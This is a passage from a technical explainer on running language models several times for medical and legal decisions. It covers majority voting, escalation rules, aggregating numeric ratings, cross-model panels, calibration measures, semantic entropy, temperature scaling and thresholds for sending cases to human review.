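when accuracy first rises and then falls. The example gives 2.8, so three runs are best. Real cases don't come in two neat groups, and an organisation needs a set of cases with known answers to estimate the probabilities.

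A simpler check, described in Liu (2026), *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, needs only two runs per case. It uses cases with two possible answers, where the correct one is known, and counts the cases where only one run is right and those where neither is. If a model is right more than half the time, a three-run vote is guaranteed to raise its average accuracy exactly when the first count is more than twice the second. For example, counts of 30 and 10 out of 100 cases meet this condition, though ruling out luck would take a larger sample.

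Voting can still help when the check fails. In the 90/40 mixture, 33% of pairs have one right answer and 18.5% have none, which falls just short of the condition, yet a three-run vote is still slightly more accurate than a single run. Data from two runs narrow the average accuracy of a three-run vote to a range of at most 12.5 percentage points, but can leave the accuracy of a vote over unlimited runs almost completely undetermined.

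### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a model less accurate on an individual question. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-run vote with that of a single run.

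Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average could rise because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. Voting hurts when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, so the right answer must appear in fewer than 50% of runs, and accuracy can't fall by more than 50 points. When the right answer is the most common, even at 35% of runs, voting can raise accuracy to almost 100%. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

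Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions, predicted that voting would hurt at least a third of the other 151, and found rates of 60.3% and 65.6%, so the result was not a chance find in the data. But the count treats all losses alike, whatever their size. If a model gets a question right in 3% of runs, voting over many runs will lower its accuracy on that question to about zero, and the question counts as harmed. Many such losses are to be expected when a model is right only a third of the time or less.

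Voting could be much more accurate if one knew in advance how many runs suited each question. Choosing the best number for every question gave accuracies of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are too optimistic because the same runs were used to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single run at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

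Two ways of capturing that gain without knowing the answers failed:

- **Agreement.** The first method drew eight runs and accepted their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed. Otherwise it held the full vote. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below voting on everything. It did save computing, using 40 and 46 runs per question on average.
- **Entropy.** The second drew four runs and accepted their most common answer if the model's next-token probabilities had, on average, been concentrated on few tokens. Accuracy again stayed within a tenth of a point of the full vote.

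The entropy method mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because it averaged over whole answers, and only one token in Qwen's average answer of 602 was the chosen option. Bahuguna then looked at Qwen's probabilities for the option letter itself. Even in runs that contradicted the most common answer, Qwen typically gave the chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one. Among runs of the same question, it was not detectably more certain of right answers than of wrong ones. The model seems to have settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, and the variation seems to come from the reasoning before it. Bahuguna has no explanation for why the agreement method failed.

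Bahuguna also tried to reconstruct a method, based on the work of Chen and colleagues, for using a small sample to choose the number of runs. The reconstruction first appeared to beat a simple alternative, but Bahuguna later withdrew that conclusion because the advantage did not hold up reliably over 20 repetitions with different random seeds.

These findings may not carry over to the models that hospitals or courts would use now. Both tested models are small and have no special training in reasoning, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The questions' wrong options are deliberately plausible, which makes a popular wrong answer more likely. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the others needed longer outputs than the budget allowed. The study shows that a flat or rising average can hide harm to most cases, but it doesn't show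 how often that happens with a leading model.

### Tests on medical and legal tasks

*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, already recommends submitting a case three to five times, looking for the majority answer, and checking it against guidelines and expert judgment. In its example, four of five runs rate a heart-failure patient at high risk of returning to hospital. Recent tests suggest that taking the majority answer often adds little accuracy in itself.

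The largest of them, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026), tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor, and self-care. Taking each model's most common answer to a case lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with changes ranging from −5 to +4 points across models.

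Most of the errors were on the 13 self-care cases, where the models usually recommended seeing a doctor. A single run occasionally gives the right advice on such a case, but a majority vote discards it. Repeated runs of the same model also often agreed. On every case, GPT-4.5 was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten, so voting could not change its accuracy.

A triage test from October 2026 also produced errors that voting could not fix. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran 50 scenarios ten times each on a language model without added tools. The model was right every time on 28 and wrong every time on 12, so no vote over those runs could have got more than 38 right. The paper's own triage system, which builds on a language model, was right in every run on 47.

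On medical images, the benefit of voting depended on the model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) ran 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times on each of four models.

| Model | First run | 5-run vote | 10-run vote | 20-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
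| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 44 or fewer | 44 |

The table gives the number of cases right out of 94. GPT-4o's ten-run vote was right on 43. Only Claude's improvement was statistically significant. The baseline is each model's first run, which varies by chance, so part of Claude's gain could come from an unlucky first run. Han and colleagues suggest that voting did not help Gemini because it tended to make the same errors from run to run.

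Voting may also improve results on one set of cases but not on another. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* tested voting on three small models that screen speech for signs of cognitive impairment. On the validation data, voting lowered the F1 score of two models by 0.03 and left the third unchanged. On the test data, it raised the score of two models, one of them by 0.05, and lowered the third by 0.01.

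Agents that work in several steps also seem to gain little from voting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a vote over three runs added between zero and two points of accuracy. It attributes the small gain to agents' tendency to take the same wrong action early in each run, which commits them to a wrong path.

Voting works better for grading. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models rate each text three times. The majority rating matched human judgments better than a typical single run did, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it matched them better than even the best of the three runs.

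Voting would probably make a model's answers to close legal disputes more consistent, but not more accurate. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study agreed with the court about half the time. More votes on a particular dispute help a model match the court's decision only if it already reaches that decision more often than not.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

A majority vote gives the same weight to a missed emergency as to a false alarm. Suppose a patient is having a heart attack, but the model answers "emergency" in only 30% of runs. A majority vote over five runs would catch the emergency 16% of the time, which is worse than a single run. A rule that escalates the case if any of the five runs returns "emergency" would catch it 83% of the time.

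The same rule also escalates 23% of cases that the model labels an emergency in only 5% of runs. A hospital might see 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are emergencies like the one above and 980 are harmless cases with this 5% rate.

| Rule | Emergencies caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 6 | 49 |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | 3 | 1 |
| At least 2 of 5 runs | 9 | 22 |
| At least 1 of 5 runs | 17 | 222 |

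Flagging an emergency when at least two of five runs report one catches more emergencies than a single run and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold from two runs to one catches about seven more emergencies but adds 200 false alarms, or roughly 28 for each extra emergency caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed emergency and on how many needless visits the hospital can handle. A majority vote sets the threshold at three runs without taking either factor into account.

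The number of runs has to be fixed in advance. If someone keeps rerunning cases under the any-run rule, it will eventually classify almost every patient as an emergency. With 20 runs, the rule escalates 64% of the harmless cases.

Researchers use the same idea to screen abstracts for medical reviews, where missing a relevant study is worse than including an irrelevant one. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* combined pairs of decisions from models and people. Including an abstract if either judge wanted it gave higher sensitivity, and 66 of these pairs missed no relevant study in a development set of 800. Requiring both judges to agree gave higher precision on average.

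An escalation rule helps only if the model's rare warnings tend to be right. When Kopka and colleagues took the most urgent of the ten answers, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points, because the models already recommended too much care. Taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points. For o4-mini-high, it increased the share of self-care cases answered correctly from 48% to 77%.

The least-urgent rule would be dangerous in practice, as Kopka and colleagues warn. Their set included only two emergencies, so overall accuracy barely reflects them. GPT-5 missed one of these emergencies in two of ten runs without reasoning and three of ten with reasoning. A majority vote would still have sent that patient to emergency care, but the least-urgent rule would not have.

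### Ratings and decisions with several parts

The most common value is usually a poor summary of repeated numeric ratings. Five runs might return 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. The most common rating is 1, although three of the five runs gave 3 or higher. The median, or middle value, is 3, and the mean is 2.8.

The mean uses the exact value of every score, but one unusual run can change it a lot. If five risk scores are 10, 68, 70, 71 and 72, the mean is about 58 and the median is 70. A clinic that admits patients with a score of 65 or more would send this patient home if it used the mean and admit them if it used the median. The median is safer if the 10 came from a misread number. But if the 10 reflects something important that the other runs left out, neither the mean nor the median will show it, so somebody should read that run.

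Neither the mean nor the median works well when the scores form two groups. Five scores near 20 and five near 80 have a mean and a median of about 50, which is far from every score. For ordered categories such as triage levels, the median is usually better because it depends only on the order of the levels, whereas the mean treats the levels as evenly spaced.

Voting, like counting flips, is harder with longer outputs because different wordings of the same decision can split the vote. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* notes that voting works best with short answers that a program can match exactly.

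One solution is to vote on each part of a decision. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to doctors' visits. The system runs the model several times in parallel, takes a majority vote on each element of the assessment, and feeds the results into a fixed decision tree that produces the code.

Voting on the parts can give a different result from voting on the decision. Suppose an insurer pays a claim only if the policy was in force and the event is covered:

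| | Policy in force? | Event covered? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Two out of three runs result in a refusal of the claim. But two out of three also output that the policy was in force, and two out of three output that the event is covered, so a majority vote on each question separately would lead the insurer to pay. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can arise in any court with several judges. Voting on each question separately has the advantage that the final decision follows from stated findings, but the insurer should choose the method before it sees any results.

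Voting also needs a rule for ties. The billing system takes the first prediction in its sorted list, regardless of the merits of the case. A triage system could instead resolve ties in favor of the more urgent level.

### Votes across different models

Repeated runs of one model share its misconceptions, so another option is to let different models vote. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* tested this on grading the severity of complications after liver surgery. A vote among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, chose the right grade in 78.6% of cases, more than any single model in the study. Adding GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro raised this to 79.4%. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* similarly found that combinations of five models generally matched or beat the best single model at open-ended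 diagnosis.

Other combinations of models have done no better than their best model alone. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* asked five models 203 exam questions five times each. The most common of the 25 answers to each question was right 84.2% of the time, while o1, the best of the five, averaged 84.0% alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models did worse on legal questions than the best model alone, with 84.3% correct compared with 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote.

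*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how shared errors limit a vote. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of the share that is right is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With a correlation of 0.3, fifteen models give the same variance as about three independent ones, and no number of models would be equivalent to more than 3.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. An organisation that picks the three best models for its panel may therefore get less variety than it expects.

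A panel of models can also be set to give no answer when too few of them agree. In *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging*, six models answered 226 questions about eye disease. At least four models agreed on 182 questions, and 89.6% of those shared answers were right. Accepting whichever answer had the most votes, without ties, gave answers to 213 questions, of which 85.4% were right. Of the 31 answers this looser rule added, 19 were right.

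Voting across models doesn't remove run-to-run variance, because each model's answer is still a random draw. If two models give opposite decisions on a case and a third splits 50/50 across runs, the majority decision also splits 50/50.

### What the extra runs cost

The time and tokens needed for a vote rise almost in proportion to the number of runs. In the ultrasound study, GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to answer a case once. Twenty runs took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. Running them in parallel, as the billing system does, avoids most of the delay but not the expense of the extra tokens.

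Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting over repeated answers is increasingly wasteful because current models solve most problems the first time. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, a gain of 1.6 points for about fifteen times the tokens.

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion for a high-stakes decision. The error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, a drop of four fifths, and three runs were enough to remove more than half of the errors. The study was small and used a second model to choose among the answers instead of counting votes, so it is only rough evidence about ordinary voting. A hospital might pay for three runs to prevent half of its errors if its own cases showed the same gain.

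A five-run vote between two decisions can stop as soon as three runs agree, because the remaining runs can't change the result. This takes an average of 3.9 runs for the chest-pain file and 3.2 for a file that splits 95/5. A rule that escalates on any "emergency" answer can stop at the first one, but it needs all five runs to clear a patient.

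## Calibration: whether disagreement measures doubt

A vote over ten runs gives a hospital a decision and a margin. If seven of the ten runs rate the chest-pain patient urgent, the hospital could treat the 70% as a measure of how far to trust the majority. This works only if the majority is right in about 70% of the cases with 70% agreement. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches accuracy in this way at every level.

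Testing calibration requires a right answer, which dilemmas with two defensible options don't have. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' disagreement on these dilemmas also didn't track the physicians' disagreement.

### Measuring a confidence figure

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. It also differs from discrimination, which is how well the confidence figure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

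Suppose that 90% of runs agree on each of 100 cases, and the majority is right in 70 of them. The model is overconfident by 20 points. On another 100 cases, 60% of runs agree and the majority is right in 40, so the gap is again 20 points.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of this gap. An evaluator sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence and weights each bin by its number of cases, $n_b$, out of a total of $N$:

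$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

In the example, the ECE is 0.20.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the first 100 cases, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong answer adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Reporting 70% on every case would have given an average of 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

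*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Over all 200 cases in the example, the AUROC is 0.65.

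Subtracting 20 points from every figure would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.65, because the order of the cases would stay the same. Reporting the overall accuracy, 55%, for each of the 200 cases would also reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5. A hospital that sees only the ECE or only the AUROC can therefore easily misjudge the figure.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

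A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This adds only a few tokens, but the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, so the percentage can also change between runs.

**Reading token probabilities.** If the model answers in one word, the probability of that word comes directly from the answer distribution. If it reasons first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it has just written. In the notation of the first section, this is $P(a \mid x, z)$ for one trace $z$, while the hospital wants $P(a \mid x)$. The two can be very different. In Bahuguna's test, Qwen gave its chosen letter a probability close to 1 even in runs that contradicted the majority.

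Content moderation has the same problem. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the label probabilities of reasoning models clustered near 0 and 1. Sampling many complete runs and combining them into one estimate moved some of these extreme values towards the middle. Sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best.

Uncertainty averaged over every token may be a more reliable sign of a wrong answer than uncertainty at the answer itself. *Don't Blink* (2026) compared the two in nine combinations of model and dataset. Whether entropy at the answer was higher or lower for wrong answers depended on the model and the dataset. Average entropy over the whole output was higher for wrong answers in all nine. But a measure can be higher for wrong answers on average and still be of little use for judging a single case, and Bahuguna found a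 similar measure almost useless.

The modal share, the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, can be measured without access to the model's internals, so it works with any provider. It can also reveal doubt that token probabilities miss. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of Qwen 0.5B, a very small model that answered "D" with a token entropy of zero but gave D, A, B, D and C across five samples. A model that put nearly all its probability on D would almost never produce those samples under the same conditions, so the two measurements probably used different settings.

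**Semantic entropy.** Counting exact matches fails when the answers are free text. Ten triage reports with ten different wordings have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten runs, even if they all recommend the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Their method has three steps:

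1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of each group $c$ and take the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of runs in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well. If seven of the ten triage reports mean "urgent" and three mean "non-urgent", the entropy is 0.61, the same as when the model answers in one word.

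Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models tested, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

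Semantic entropy can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when a television service was launched sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable because it put these in separate groups. A hospital would have to decide in advance whether "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor within four hours" are the same advice. Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats on every run. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that its AUROC on questions about common misconceptions was only 0.58.

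### Stated confidence and agreement on ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues compared these approaches on newer models, using the same 94 ultrasound cases and 20 runs per case as in their test of voting. They set the temperature to 1.0 and had the models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. They also devised a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by those runs' average stated confidence. If 14 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

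| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

"Stated" is the confidence from the first run, and "agreement" is the modal share over 20 runs.

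Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence at ranking answers for only one model, Gemini, whose stated confidence was little better than chance. For the other three, the two AUROCs differ by at most 0.04, and each has a margin of error of about ±0.1. Agreement was also worse calibrated than stated confidence for GPT-5.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. Ignoring the 20 runs and reporting each model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every case would give a Brier score of about 0.25 for Claude, 0.20 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5. Using raw agreement as the confidence gave 0.32, 0.18 and 0.22. Agreement beat the constant only for Gemini, and for Claude it was a good deal worse.

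The combined score had the lowest ECE of the three measures for every model, and it was the only one that ranked GPT-4o's answers significantly better than chance. But Han and colleagues devised it after collecting the data, and they say it needs testing on other cases. It may also be better calibrated simply because the models were overconfident. The score multiplies agreement by stated confidence, and when both are below 100%, the result is lower than either. For example, 90% agreement and 80% stated confidence give 0.72. An entropy-based score in the study, which was better calibrated than agreement for all four models, may have benefited in the same way, since it gives a 90/10 split a score of 0.80 rather than 0.90. Either score could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

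The ECE figures are also imprecise. If 94 cases were spread evenly over ten bins, even perfect calibration would produce an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. GPT-5's 0.10 is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, but GPT-4o's 0.36 is clearly poor.

Stated confidence varied enough between runs to affect its usefulness. For Claude, confidence from the first run had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the average over the runs that gave the majority answer. For Gemini, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.66. Han and colleagues suspect that the apparent advantage of Claude's first run was partly luck, and they advise against relying on a single output.

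In earlier clinical tests, too, agreement usually ranked answers better than stated confidence or token probabilities did. These 2024 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and their predecessors measured agreement over 15 runs, and also found that stated confidence was too high. Han and colleagues also cite a radiology study by Huppertz and colleagues, in which accuracy stayed below 50% even when stated confidence was highest.

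### Why 70% agreement may not mean 70% right

In some models, the share of runs that agree on an answer is naturally close to the probability that the answer is right, but this is usually not true of the kind of model that hospitals and courts use. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, on trivia and maths questions. In over 650 experiments on models of many sizes, they compared how often the model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right.

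Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how training works. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict the training text better if it moved some probability to other answers, so training should remove the gap.

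This explanation requires the model to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but not for a long calculation. The explanation also requires training that rewards accurate prediction, but the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant often reward something else, such as answers people prefer.

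The experiments fit both parts of the explanation. Models with assistant training were typically overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

Base models were unexpectedly underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. Assistant models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems.

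A commercial reasoning model has had assistant training and writes out its reasoning, so neither condition for calibration holds. Agreement between its runs could be higher than its accuracy on one task and lower on another. A clinic can't learn the size or even the direction of this error from a published study, so it has to compare agreement with accuracy on cases like its own.

### Sampling temperature and temperature scaling

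Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with the patient. In the one-word version of the chest-pain example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raised agreement from 70% to 99%. The most common answer stayed the same, and so did how often it was right, so at most one of the two percentages can be calibrated. At temperature 0, agreement is close to 100% on every case, so it gives the hospital almost no information.

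*Generating with Confidence* (2023) warned that sampling-based measures should not be expected to work at very low temperatures. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes that very high temperatures add variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, got its best results at a temperature of 0.5, though Farquhar and colleagues later used 1.

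Perhaps no single temperature suits every task. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 for one model on trivia questions and at 0.3 for the same model on maths problems. They proposed using a different temperature for each of five runs, spaced evenly from 0.1 to 1.0. On average, this came within 3.8% of the result with the best temperature for each task, compared with 5.3% for a single temperature chosen for its average performance on other tasks. The models were small and are now old. Many current models have a fixed temperature, so the method can't be used with them.

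*Temperature scaling* sounds like the same thing but has a different purpose. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish a temperature that a user sets by hand to control variety from one that an analyst fits to labelled data to correct confidence. The arithmetic is the same for both. In temperature scaling, the analyst takes $n$ cases with known answers $y_i$ and chooses the temperature $\tau$ that gives those answers the highest probability overall:

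$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\min_{\tau > 0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P_\tau(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Fitting $\tau$ penalizes very confident wrong answers heavily, so an overconfident model gets a $\tau$ above 1, which lowers its confidence figures. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a value of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. That value lowers a confidence of 96% to 72%.

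The correction doesn't change which answer a classifier ranks first, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. With two possible answers, it also leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can fix the ECE but not the AUROC. The labelled cases used to fit the correction must be separate from those used to test it. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 questions for each.

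An analyst can also fit a temperature to labelled data and then sample at that temperature, which changes how often the runs agree. This can change how the cases rank by uncertainty. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, and the ranking improved. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy for Qwen was 0.57 at temperature 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature. The gain was smaller on trivia questions, from 0.83 at 0.5 to 0.85 at the fitted temperature. Calibration improved with more runs, but the gains started to level off at around ten.

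Fitting $\tau$ to a small set of labelled cases can make calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model happens to get all of the cases right, the best-fitting $\tau$ falls to zero, which makes the model completely certain of everything. They suggest keeping $\tau$ at or above 1 so that the correction never raises confidence.

If a provider hides the token scores, a hospital can apply the same correction to the vote shares, but unanimous cases stay at 100% whatever the value of $\tau$. It is simpler to look up how often unanimous answers have been right before. If the runs were unanimous on 200 past cases and right on 186 of them, the confidence for the next unanimous case should be 93%.

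### When to send a case to a person

A confidence figure is useful if it changes what happens to a case. Let $c$ be the confidence that the model's answer is right, $L$ the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of having a person review the case, in the same units. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-c)L$, so the case should go to a person when

$$(1-c)\,L > r$$

If an error costs 50 and a review costs 2, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2/50, or 4%. The hospital should refer every case with confidence below 96%.

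This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only 80%, each review prevents less harm, and the threshold drops to 95%. The threshold also depends on which error is possible. Suppose a missed emergency counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as 5. A "non-urgent" rating then needs 96% confidence to go through without review, but an "urgent" rating needs only 60%. At 70% calibrated confidence, the chest-pain patient's "urgent" rating could stand, while a "non-urgent" rating should go to a doctor.

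If a model is overconfident, the rule lets through cases it should refer. The table shows 1,000 cases with a reported confidence of 97%, just above the threshold, where each error costs 50.

| Actually right | Errors | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 70% | 300 | 15,000 | 2,000 |

The rule accepts all 1,000 cases in every row, but accepting them is cheaper only in the first row. In the second, a 7-point gap more than triples the number of errors and wastes 3,000.

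Larger gaps can be harmless if they fall away from the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, the model was right in 70% of the cases with 90% agreement. The rule would refer those cases whether the hospital used 90% or 70% as the confidence, so the 20-point error would change nothing. ECE averages the gaps over all confidence levels, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether its referrals are safe. The model's accuracy on cases just above the threshold is much more informative.

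Underconfidence wastes reviewers' time. If 90% of runs agree on cases where the majority is right 99% of the time, each review costs 2 to prevent an expected loss of 0.5.

If the threshold is 96% raw agreement and there are fewer than 25 runs, a single dissenting run is enough to refer a case to a doctor. One dissent in ten runs lowers agreement to 90%, and one in twenty lowers it to 95%. The rule therefore accepts only unanimous cases. The file that splits 95/5 has a 60% chance of ten matching runs, so whether a doctor sees it depends partly on luck. The hospital needs labelled cases to measure how often unanimous answers are right.

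Calibration matters less when the number of reviews is fixed. A clinic whose doctors can check only 100 of 1,000 similar cases a day should send them the 100 with the lowest confidence, which requires only that the cases be ranked correctly. Farquhar et al. and Lamb et al. both tested this use by withholding the most doubtful answers and measuring accuracy on the rest. Lamb et al. found that accuracy rose faster as they withheld more answers if they had first fitted the temperature to labelled data.

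## Whether consistency helps without accuracy

A clinic that sends cases to a doctor when a model's runs disagree will miss errors that the model repeats on every run. Making the model more consistent can hide more errors, because the model may start to repeat wrong answers that it used to give only on some runs. The value of consistency therefore depends on which mistakes remain.

### Two models that are right 80% of the time

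Suppose two models each rate 1,000 patients' files as urgent or non-urgent. The *fixed-error model* is wrong about the same 200 patients on every run. The *random-error model* has an independent 20% chance of being wrong about each patient on each run. Both would score about 80% on an ordinary accuracy test.

| | Fixed-error model | Random-error model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that a second run contradicts | 0% | 80% |
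| Right answers that a second run contradicts | 0% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a five-run vote | 80% | 94% |
| Accuracy of a fifteen-run vote | 80% | 99.6% |
| Patients rated wrongly at least once in ten runs | 200 | about 893 |
| Patients rated wrongly in all ten runs | 200 | almost certainly none |

Rerunning the model and voting on the answers works well for the random-error model but does nothing for the fixed-error model. However, the fixed-error model is often easier to correct. A doctor who checks one run of every file will find all 200 mistakes, and the model will still make the same ones next week. If most of the mistakes involve older women whose heart attacks began with nausea, the hospital can send such patients straight to a doctor. Checking one run of the random-error model also turns up about 200 mistakes, but only about 40 of them would recur in a second run, and nothing in the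 files would explain which patients the model got wrong.

This advantage exists only if someone knows the right answers and the mistakes share a feature that also appears in new patients' files. Without such a feature, the doctor can correct those 200 ratings but can't predict which future patients the model will rate wrongly.

Which model does less harm depends on whether a wrong rating can be undone. Suppose patients survive a disease if any one of several visits leads to treatment. After three visits, the random-error model will have missed fewer than 1% of them every time, while the fixed-error model will have missed 20% and will keep missing the same patients. Now suppose an operation permanently harms anyone who doesn't need it. If each model assesses 1,000 healthy people ten times, the random-error model will recommend the operation at least once to about 893 of them, and the fixed-error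 model to 200.

### Errors that repeat on every run

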